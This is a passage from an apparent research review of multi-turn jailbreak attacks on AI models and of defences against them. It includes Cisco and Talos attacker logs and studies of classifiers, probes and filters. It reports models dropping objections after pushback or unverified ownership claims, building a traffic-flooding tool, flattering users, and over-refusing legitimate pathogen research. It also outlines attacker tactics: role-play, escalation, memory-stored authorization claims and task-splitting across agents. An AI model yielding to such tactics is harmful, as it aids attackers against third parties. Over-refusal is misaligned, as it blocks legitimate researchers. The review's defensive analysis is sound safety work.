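The other four Claude models were similar to Opus 4.5. Single prompts succeeded against them less than 4% of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded between 13% and 16% of the time. Against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano, about 12% of multi-turn attacks succeeded, half the rate for the full model. Conley and Chang do not explain this difference. One possibility is that a smaller model sometimes lacks the knowledge to give a harmful answer, which would look like resistance.

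The single-prompt results show almost no difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the two were 13.5 points apart in the multi-turn test. Sheoran and Hao found the same kind of hidden difference in their medical conversations. Comparing models by the ratio of their increases can mislead. Cisco describes GPT-5.4's increase as ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's as fourfold, but GPT-5.4's rate rose by 22 points and Gemini's by 55.

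### What the gap can and cannot show

Amazon's three Nova models did 26 to 35 points better in the multi-turn part of the test than in the single-turn part. This is odd, because an attacker who is allowed several turns can always stop after one. The most likely reason is that the two parts used different attacks.

Conley and Chang list different topics and tactics for the two parts. Among the single prompts, the most successful tactics included impersonation and light rewording, and the most successful topics were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories with the highest success rates included murder, illegal use of forests and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Cisco's team had also chosen some prompts because they had a high success rate. The gap between a model's two scores therefore reflects differences in goals and tactics as well as the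 number of turns.

The attacker also had more tries in the multi-turn tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that a larger search budget alone can raise a success rate, and sceptics such as Yang, Lee and colleagues would expect much of the gap to disappear if the single-message attacker had as many attempts. Cisco did not run that comparison, so its results don't measure how much safety limits weaken over a conversation.

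The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. The share of conversations with at least one success could therefore be much higher. If every conversation had the same number of attacks, that share would be between about 25% and nearly 100% for GPT-5.4, and between about 11% and 54% for Claude Opus 4.5, depending on how widely the successes were spread across conversations.

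Attacks in the same conversation are also unlikely to be independent. If we treat them as independent, the margin of error for a rate near 25% is about four percentage points, based on about 466 attacks per model. If it is better to count conversations, of which there are roughly 97 per model, the margin is closer to nine points. Either way, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models is far too large to be chance, but the order of the Claude models means very little.

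Conley and Chang also sorted the attacks by strategy. Across all models, role-play succeeded most often, in 29.9% of attacks, and gradual escalation least often, in 20.0%. Success rates varied far more between models than between the five strategies tested. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Results for individual topics are much less certain, since most models faced only about five attacks on each.

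The test covers models without the instructions and filters that a company adds when it builds a product. Filters that a provider runs for every customer, such as Anthropic's classifiers for weapons topics, may still have been active. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them, and they do not say how many labels came from people and how many from programs. This is a serious gap because judges disagreed so much in other studies.

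Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings help inform Cisco AI Defense, a product it sells. This does not make the figures wrong, and Cisco did publish the Nova results, which complicate its argument, but nobody independent has checked the labels.

An earlier Cisco study tested eight open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek v3.1, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Cisco reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, with the highest rate, 92.8%, against Mistral Large-2. Cisco concludes that this weakness is a structural property of current models, open or closed. All 15 closed models failed some multi-turn attacks, but for three of them, multi-turn attacks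 succeeded less often than single prompts.

Cisco also claims that models with wider gaps tended to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability, and models with narrower gaps from companies that emphasise safety. The evidence for this is weak, because the newer study covers only five companies and there is no clear test for what a company emphasises.

### Whether reasoning mode helped

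Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice in the table because xAI offers it with and without written reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Grok became much more vulnerable with reasoning switched on, but Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reported that reasoning cut the attacks' success rate roughly in half.

Cisco's figures show that with reasoning on, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5% and that of single-prompt attacks fell from 34.2% to 24.0%, though Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly reported the opposite.

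This comparison is cleaner than the one between single prompts and conversations because both versions of Grok went through the same evaluation. But it covers only one model, and Cisco could not inspect its internals. The written reasoning may have helped Grok detect where a conversation was going, or xAI may have trained the two versions differently. Even with reasoning, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn rate of the 15.

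Reasoning does not help in every case. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 for social harms such as flattery, with four reasoning allowances from zero to 10,000 tokens. The model broke the paper's rules in 30.8% to 31.6% of checks, with no consistent change as the allowance grew. The tests covered only opening replies, so a benefit in longer conversations remains possible. The attack by Ren and colleagues also succeeded against OpenAI's o1-preview after the model had reasoned about its content policies. A model can use extra reasoning to recognise a harmful request, but also to answer it better.

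### Real conversations that began well

In a test, experimenters know how many attacks they ran, so they can calculate a failure rate. Records of real use usually lack that total, because people find failures by searching for them or when an attacker leaves files behind. Such records can prove that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory and show what the user tried and in what order, but they cannot show how often models fail. They also cannot establish what caused a failure unless somebody resends the same request with a different conversation history.

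In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI knows far more about how people use ChatGPT than any outsider, so its acknowledgment is some evidence of the problem, though not a measurement of it.

Huang and colleagues looked for evidence in WildChat, a public collection of anonymised ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. Under the researchers' rules, a chatbot should not, for example, claim to have feelings, go along with a user's false beliefs, flatter the user or use tricks to prolong the conversation. They were not looking for jailbreaks, and were motivated partly by the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a teenager who had first used it for homework and later confided in it. Huang and colleagues note that these are allegations, not court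 findings.

Huang and colleagues began with 55,207 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply had passed their checks. They then used a series of language models to search the later replies for violations. After a manual review, 229 conversations remained. Counting each broken rule once per conversation, they found 273 violations, including 126 attempts to prolong the conversation and 67 cases of flattery.

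The 0.4% from dividing 229 by 55,207 is not ChatGPT's failure rate, because the search covered only casual conversation. It therefore rejected about 90% of the second messages and ignored everything after them. The cheap model that did the first pass may also have missed violations.

Huang and colleagues selected these conversations because ChatGPT's first reply was harmless and a later one was not. A small, constant risk at every turn would also produce such conversations, so they do not show that ChatGPT became more likely to give harmful replies as a conversation went on.

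Huang and colleagues then gave the 229 conversations to 16 newer models. At each turn, the model received the original history, including ChatGPT's replies, and generated its own reply. The table shows how often each model broke at least one rule, as a share of these conversations and as a share of the opening messages in their main test.

| Model | Opening messages with a violation (%) | Conversations with a violation (%) |
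|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 32 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 91 |

All 15 models with results in both tests had a higher rate of rule-breaking in the conversations. Huang and colleagues point out that this is partly because a conversation gives a model several replies in which to break a rule. The messages also differed between the two tests. When the researchers counted individual checks instead of whole conversations, GPT-4o's rate was slightly lower in the conversations than in the other test (37.5% compared with 39.9%), while Claude Opus 4.6's was more than twice as high (64.7% compared with 30.8%).

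In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues ran 270 conversations with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemini. The conversations started from 90 opening messages in the main test, half of them from real users and half reworded by a language model. Another language model then played the user for three more turns, without knowing the rules or trying to make the tested model break them. A later reply broke the rule in 82% of conversations where the first reply had broken it, and in 46% of those where it had not.

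After a bad first reply, the rate stayed at about 68% on each later turn. After a clean first reply, it rose from 26% at turn two to 32% at turn four. This small rise could be a sign of erosion, but the user's messages also changed, and the later replies include those from conversations that already contained a bad reply. The rise at least suggests that some behaviour can worsen when no one is applying pressure.

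The rates depend on the judge. In the opening-message test, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of replies for trying to prolong the conversation, the most common violation in the later turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49% of the same replies. The judges agreed closely on the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

### What attackers wrote

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* is based on prompt logs that AI tools had saved on attackers' computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini among those tools. The logs record people trying to get work done, with no researcher setting their goals or limiting the number of turns.

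Many of the attackers claimed to own the systems they wanted to attack, and the model often accepted this without proof. Others said the work was for a security competition or a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays people to find flaws in its software. These attackers resemble the player in the guessing game who says that the game is over and the scorekeeper needs the word. None of them used elaborate encodings.

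Such claims work because a tester who has permission to probe a server and a criminal who does not can send exactly the same message. Borderline wording has little to do with it. Cisco Talos also found a user whose instructions listed the permitted targets of a real bug bounty programme, and the model's cooperation there appears to have been right. Even a perfect understanding of every sentence would not reveal who owns the server, so someone has to check that outside the conversation.

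Some users saved a claim of authorization so that it would persist across conversations. One fraud operator wrote in the assistant's stored memory that all targets were already approved. Every new session began with that statement, so clearing the conversation would not have removed it.

Others split the work across sessions and files. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks without human supervision. It had 15 written procedures and more than a dozen AI agents with different roles, none of which had the whole plan. The instructions used neutral verbs instead of openly hostile ones. Talos found successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models objected. This is the mosaic problem that Glukhov and colleagues described, with a program handing each piece to a different agent.

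None of this requires a model's safety limits to weaken during a conversation. A claim of ownership can work in the first turn, and a model may never refuse a task that is split into smaller requests. Attackers in the logs use simple versions of the tactics from the experiments, but the logs provide much less evidence about whether limits weaken as a conversation continues.

### Objections that gave way and objections that held

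The logs contain a few cases in which a model objected and then changed its mind. In one, a user was building a system to send bulk e-mail to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up for the service and called the plan close to phishing. The user disputed the law, and the model conceded part of the argument but kept its main objection. The user then claimed the addresses belonged to his own former users.

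The model accepted this and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested an excuse the user had not offered, that names in the data pointing to other companies were only internal labels. Talos found that the user had elsewhere described the data as coming from separate outside audiences.

In this documented case, the model dropped its objection after two rounds of pushback, but it is less clear that persistence was the cause. The claim about former users was new information, and if it had been true, it would have answered much of the objection. The same claim in the first message might have prevented the objection, but nobody has tested that.

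A second case is closer to plain repetition. A user who seemed to have little experience asked a model to look for flaws in companies' systems. The model often demanded proof of permission, and at one point it refused to make changes to a live system regardless of what the bug bounty rules allowed. At other times, it continued after the user simply repeated that the work was for a bug bounty. The logs contain examples of this, but Talos does not report how often the repetition worked.

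In another case the model complied first and objected later. A user asked for a tool that floods a computer with traffic, supposedly to test protection on a home network, and after some discussion the model built the basic tool. The user later mentioned nearly 2,000 Android televisions that he seemed to control. The model began to object, and it kept objecting when he insisted that the devices were his own virtual machines. The conversation history seems to have made the model more cautious by revealing what the tool was for, but only after the model had delivered it.

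An attack can also go ahead when a model keeps refusing to help. One user spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help him find flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

Talos concludes that the safeguards provided little protection. Its examples support this for the people whose logs it found, but those people had left logs behind by mistake, and Talos chose the cases to illustrate a range of uses. Attackers who gave up after one refusal may have left little worth reporting. Talos does not give the total number of harmful requests or refusals, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate.

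### The July 2026 investigation of biological queries

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of what chatbots had told users about poisons and biological weapons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates it to 25 July. The investigation is relevant here as evidence about refusals, and this section omits the details of the queries.

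According to Digital Trends, the *Journal* reported that hundreds of users had put such questions to ChatGPT after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism later read some of the conversations and judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved. By 2024, OpenAI had reportedly found in its own testing that extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous guidance.

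The figure of "hundreds" counts people who asked. It does not measure how many received a harmful answer or how many got past an initial refusal by persisting, so the real users' conversations cannot count as confirmed cases of a refusal wearing down. Judging how dangerous an accurate answer was would also require knowing whether the user had the skill and equipment to use it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it applied extra safeguards for biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

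The investigation also described a test in which Cisco researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Amy Chang, who leads the company's AI threat research, told the *Journal* that no model can be fully protected from a user who is persistent enough. The test shows that such failures were possible on three leading products, but it is hard to judge how easy they were without knowing the number of attempts.

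*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) puts an 88% success rate beside its headline claim about biological weapons, which makes the result look more precise than it was. That number appears to be the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning in Cisco's May test, which covered many kinds of harm, so it is not a success rate for biological queries. Grok was also not one of the three chatbots in the reported five-turn test.

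Refusing more questions about biology would also do harm, because the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines and medicines. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. During an outbreak of hantavirus, a serious infection that rodents carry, Anthropic's stricter limits on Claude reportedly interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who needed information about a pathogen.

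A public-health researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question, and both may ask again after a refusal. If a model treats persistence as a sign of bad intent, it will also penalise the researcher who explains why the refusal was a mistake. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI now combines the model's training with account bans and additional checks on sensitive biological queries.

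## Defences tested against multi-turn attacks

A defence can fail by letting a harmful reply through or by blocking a harmless one. A program that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless researchers also report how many harmless requests the defence blocked. It also matters whether the attackers could adapt, since a defence that stops known attacks may not stop someone who has studied how the defence works. Researchers need to test for false refusals in long harmless conversations as well as on single prompts, because every extra turn gives the defence another chance to block an honest user.

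### Training

Circuit breaking, which was trained on single-turn exchanges, did little to stop Crescendo. One possible remedy is to train on multi-turn conversations too, and the X-Teaming and ActorBreaker attack papers both released safety dialogues for this purpose. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) doubt that retraining will be enough, because attackers can combine and adapt their messages in more ways than a fixed dataset can cover.

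If a developer trains a model on X-Teaming's dialogues and then tests it with X-Teaming, the results mainly show whether the model recognises X-Teaming's attacks. A better test would use attack methods that were not used in training. It would also include harmless conversations that begin like attacks, since a student's questions about the history of chemistry can look just like the start of an ActorBreaker attack.

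Safe completion, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the model's output instead of the user's intent. In principle this reduces needless refusals, because the model can answer the harmless part of a borderline request.

Wang, Sycara and Xie, in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, published in the CVPR 2026 Findings, tested GPT-5 with an attacker that claims a legitimate purpose from the start and keeps its story consistent. The attacker adapts to each reply, can have the model regenerate an answer, and can pursue different parts of an answer in separate branches. The researchers divide each reply $y$ into a direct answer and any alternative that the model offers instead. Their judge $f$ counts the reply as harmful if either part is:

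$$f(y) = \max\{f(y_{\text{direct}}),\ f(y_{\text{alternative}})\}$$

In the guessing game, the host might refuse to name the object but offer to explain how its glass sides keep the wind off the flame. Wang and colleagues call this para-jailbreaking. The table gives success rates, in percent, on 100 AdvBench goals. Qwen-Plus wrote the messages for both attacks.

| Target | Crescendo | Feigned intent, total | In the direct answer | Only in the alternative |
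|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 59 | 25 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 63 | 12 | 51 |

On another 100 goals, about weapons and cybercrime, the attack succeeded on 63% against GPT-5 and 53% against Claude. Testing only with Crescendo would have made both models seem almost immune.

Wang and colleagues conclude that safe completion introduces new weaknesses, but their results don't establish this because they did not compare GPT-5 with a version of itself that had ordinary refusal training. GPT-5 gave harmful direct answers less often than any of the other three models, and Claude also leaked harmful material in its alternatives. GPT-4o's zero in the last column is not evidence that it was safer, since it had nearly always given a harmful direct answer already. The results do suggest that developers need to score the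 alternatives a model offers as strictly as its direct answers. All the goals were harmful, so the trial did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests.

### A risk score that carries over between turns

THRD is a set of filters around a model, and it needs no retraining. One filter rates the user's latest message from 1 to 5. Others check the whole conversation for signs of escalation and the model's last reply for anything that might help with later harm. The program then computes

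$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1}$$

where $R_i$ is the rating of the message at turn $i$ and $\Omega_{i-1}$ combines the warnings from the turn before. The bracket shrinks as $R_i$ grows, so earlier warnings count most when the latest message looks harmless. Suppose $\Omega_{i-1} = 2$. A message rated 3 then scores $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, which is above the refusal threshold of 3.5. Without the warnings it would score 3, and the model would answer with extra caution. A score that doesn't fall for three turns in a row incurs a further penalty. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in that conversation.

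Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores several branches of a conversation at once. For comparison, they applied two defences designed for single prompts, PROACT and SAGE, separately at every turn. (This SAGE is unrelated to the testing framework of the same name.) The table gives the attacks' success rates on HarmBench goals and the share of harmless XSTest prompts each system refused, both in percent.

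| Model | Defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 100 | 84.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PROACT | 63.5 | 2.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAGE | 86.2 | 4.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | THRD | 4.0 | 2.1 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 86.7 | 84.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | PROACT | 47.4 | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | SAGE | 17.5 | 6.7 | 99.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | THRD | 1.6 | 0.6 | 18.8 |

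PROACT stopped nearly all of Tempest's attacks but let through about half or more of X-Teaming's, so testing a defence against only one attack method can be very misleading. SAGE on Llama refused almost every harmless prompt in the test, which shows why the last column matters.

Much of THRD's protection came from the filter that checks the conversation history. When Ma and colleagues removed it, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. THRD caught only 18% of X-Teaming's attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama at the first turn, and most of the rest at the second. The order of the turns seems to matter much less. Shuffling the history raised Tempest's success rate by about half a percentage point, which is weak support for the paper's claim that the filter relies on order.

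THRD raised the false refusal rate on XSTest by 2.8 percentage points for both models. But XSTest consists of single prompts, so it cannot measure how refusing the rest of a conversation affects honest users. If THRD wrongly refused 0.5% of harmless messages, it would cut off about 10% of harmless conversations within 20 turns, since $1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.095$. The chance of a wrongful refusal grows over repeated turns, as does an attacker's chance of success. Ma and colleagues accept that the rule may be too strict for general products. The checks also took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card.

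X-Teaming and Tempest both adapt to the replies they receive, but neither was designed to defeat THRD. Ma and colleagues warn that an attack designed to do so, or one that spreads its intent over a much longer conversation, might do better.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and a language model generates training examples of both. The training data also includes translations, paraphrases and generated attacks, some of them multi-turn. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

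In a first trial, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject, but the prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary, an improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

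Unlike those 10,000 fixed prompts, participants in a public demonstration in February 2025 could adapt their attacks. They tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which gave them more help than a real attacker could expect.

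In this design, the output classifier reads the reply without the user's messages, so it can miss a code that the user and the model have agreed on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some attackers had used this gap and others had scattered a request through a longer harmless text. Such disguises make the model less capable. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two of the attacks.

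Their replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It takes more compute to run, so they next put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a probe on the model's activations does this first check and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

Paid participants attacked all four systems. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

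| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused (%) | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The counts are too small to rank the systems. If the exchange classifier were no stronger than the old design, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together allowed eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. This combined result is better evidence of improvement, although Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded models between trials.

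No paid participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty results understated what specialists could do.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the old design. But Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design's rate at 0.073%, so by their own measurements the rate fell by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The rates come from real traffic, but an average over all queries doesn't show how often the system interrupts a long harmless conversation. We also can't compare these rates with XSTest rates, such as the 45% for Sheoran and Hao's medical classifier, because XSTest's prompts are designed to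 resemble unsafe ones.

Participants could use any technique, so the bounty results cover multi-turn attacks but don't measure them separately. The bounty also covered only weapons topics, where harmful requests may be easier to distinguish from harmless ones than in topics such as harassment.

### Signals inside the model

The probe in Anthropic's final system costs almost nothing because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. Training it raised a difficulty that affects any detector for conversations. The label describes the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the text as it arrives, and the beginning of an attack may be perfectly harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training error at each token $t$ by

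$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's harm score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant. Tokens with low scores have very little weight, so the training doesn't push the probe to call a harmless opening harmful. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, which nearly matched a much more expensive classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attackers in this test could not adapt, because the exchanges already existed.

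Other detectors use gradients. A gradient describes how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. A method called GradSafe pairs the user's message $x$ with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for that reply. Unsafe messages tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the detector scores a new message by

$$S(x) = \cos(\nabla L(x),\ g_{\text{unsafe}})$$

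where $L(x)$ measures how unlikely the model finds "Sure" after $x$, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for known unsafe messages.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja et al., 2026) extends GradSafe to conversations by scoring every run of a few consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. On Llama-3.1-8B, using runs of three messages, the detector separated the 537 attack conversations in the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset from 183 generated harmless conversations almost perfectly (AUC 0.98).

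Sheta and colleagues then replaced the generated conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, 580 of them long, and the AUC fell to 0.76. The threshold that had flagged 9% of the generated conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Some of those flags may have been correct, since they noticed jailbreak templates in the sample and left them in. But a product that flagged that many of its users' conversations would be useless, and testing only on generated conversations would not have revealed the problem.

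This detector did worse with more context, with an AUC of 0.81 when it scored messages one at a time and 0.74 when it scored all of a user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues think harmless turns dilute the signal, much as unrelated messages let a split request through in the earlier example with arrows. Even the best setting caught only 51% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations.

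The detector did even worse on 149 successful Crescendo attacks. The AUC was 0.50 for single messages, no better than guessing, and 0.31 for runs of three messages, so the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats. Crescendo had not adapted to the detector, but its user messages are mild, and the harmful text appears in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't read. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the full history worked best, but no setting reached an AUC above 0.59 even for the human attacks.

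Husieva and Alvarez found that harm was easier to detect in a model's activations when they included the full conversation history, and THRD did much worse without its history filter. The earlier turns therefore contain useful evidence, but a detector may not be able to use it just by taking in more text.

### Six defences that act on the user's input

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited six defences on open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about an attack and what they expected to happen if that assumption was false.

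| Defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies | Small changes to the spelling break the attack |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | The attack is a short block added to a plainly harmful request |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides some words, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote | Filling the gaps removes the attack |
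| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt several times and takes a vote | Rewording breaks the attack |
| Perplexity filtering | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | The attack reads like gibberish |
| Sequential monitoring | Adds up evidence of harm over the turns and stops the conversation at a threshold | Harm scores rise once the attack begins |

The first five assumptions suit attacks that add a computer-generated string to a harmful request, but not fluent requests whose harm lies in the meaning. A few misspellings or a faithful rewording leave that meaning intact. The text also looks ordinary and has no separate block to delete.

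SmoothLLM's guarantee shows what happens when an assumption fails. If each of $N$ altered copies has a probability $\alpha$ of no longer working as an attack, the vote stops the attack with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% when $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.2% when $\alpha = 0.1$. Voting greatly strengthens a defence that usually works, but it cannot fix one that usually fails.

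Without any defence, 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. With the five defences for single prompts, the averages ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. Two models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4, accounted for nearly all the successes whichever defence was in place.

Attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe. Some of these increases probably have another cause. Erase-and-Check is a filter that only blocks prompts, so it shouldn't be able to make a model more compliant, yet the attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% when it was used. Random variation in the replies or the judge's labels could explain that rise, and would also make average changes of two or three points hard to interpret. The largest increase,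 from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, may be a real effect, but one increase of that size is not very surprising among 30 comparisons.

Sequential monitoring is the only one of the six intended for conversations. It keeps a running total

$$G_i = \max(0,\ G_{i-1} + \ell_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is positive when turn $i$ looks more like part of an attack than like harmless talk. In 6,000 four-turn attack conversations, 42.1% of attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 5% for OLMo-3.1 to 76% for DeepSeek-R1, although both had resisted all 100 single prompts. The paper's summary table puts the 42.1% beside the 13.3% average and lists a difference of 28.8 points. That isn't the monitor's effect, because one figure comes from conversations and the other from single prompts without a defence.

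The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so an alarm did not indicate that an attack had succeeded. Pratap and colleagues count the alarms in the other conversations as false positives, but those conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so the alarms may have been correct. Earlier researchers had reported that this kind of monitor stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. They had not specified how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues supplied the rule above. A simple keyword check produced the scores in half of the conversations, and the monitor might do much better with a better scorer.

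The attackers in the audit knew nothing about the defences and did not adapt to them, so the test that the defences failed was an easy one. An attacker who adapted could only have done better. The audit did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

### Ending conversations, banning accounts and limiting access

A provider can also act on the conversation or the account. THRD's rule of refusing everything after one refusal has nearly the same effect as ending the conversation. Without that rule, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, so some attackers succeed after a refusal if they can continue the conversation. But they can still open a new conversation and use what they learned in the last one, as the attack by Novikova and colleagues does.

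Resetting the conversation history removes concessions that might have weakened the model, but it also removes refusals that might have protected it. A reset doesn't help if the attacker's claims remain in stored memory, as in one case Cisco Talos found.

Repeated attempts are riskier for attackers when a provider can close their accounts. Anthropic says that in normal use it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and investigate them. The 339 participants who passed at least one question in its demonstration averaged nearly 900 chats each. Real attackers might lose their accounts after far fewer chats, so the demonstration may have underestimated the protection a product offers.

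Bans can also hit innocent users. If a classifier refused 0.05% of harmless messages at random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have about a 1.4% chance of three or more refusals. But false refusals probably aren't random and fall mostly on people who work with dangerous subjects, such as researchers who study pathogens. An automatic ban after a few refusals would therefore tend to remove the people with the best reasons to ask about those subjects.

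Exact limits on access hold however long the user argues. In the BLINDSPOT scenario, for example, a separate program could look for the manager's approval in the company's records and withhold the confidential report if there is none. Users who do have approval would still get the report, as long as the records are right. Such a limit doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful.

### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

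The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts attack the safeguards on leading models and works with developers to improve them. The clearest sign of progress comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. For requests related to biological misuse, AISI's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

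The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two models on one of the subjects that companies guard most heavily, and it doesn't separate conversations from single messages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the one high-risk jailbreak of its final system took 30 hours to find. The people and questions differed from AISI's, so the two figures don't form a trend. An attacker who wants a single harmful answer may need much less time than one who wants a method that works on every question.

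*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that how hard models are to jailbreak differs greatly between subjects because companies have invested in protecting against some misuse requests. For some other requests, the speaker's team can jailbreak models in only about ten minutes. Jailbreaking the latest models takes about 30 minutes for some providers and about five hours for others.

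In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If programs can take over the search for jailbreaks, the number of hours a human expert needs to find one will be a less useful measure of a model's security.
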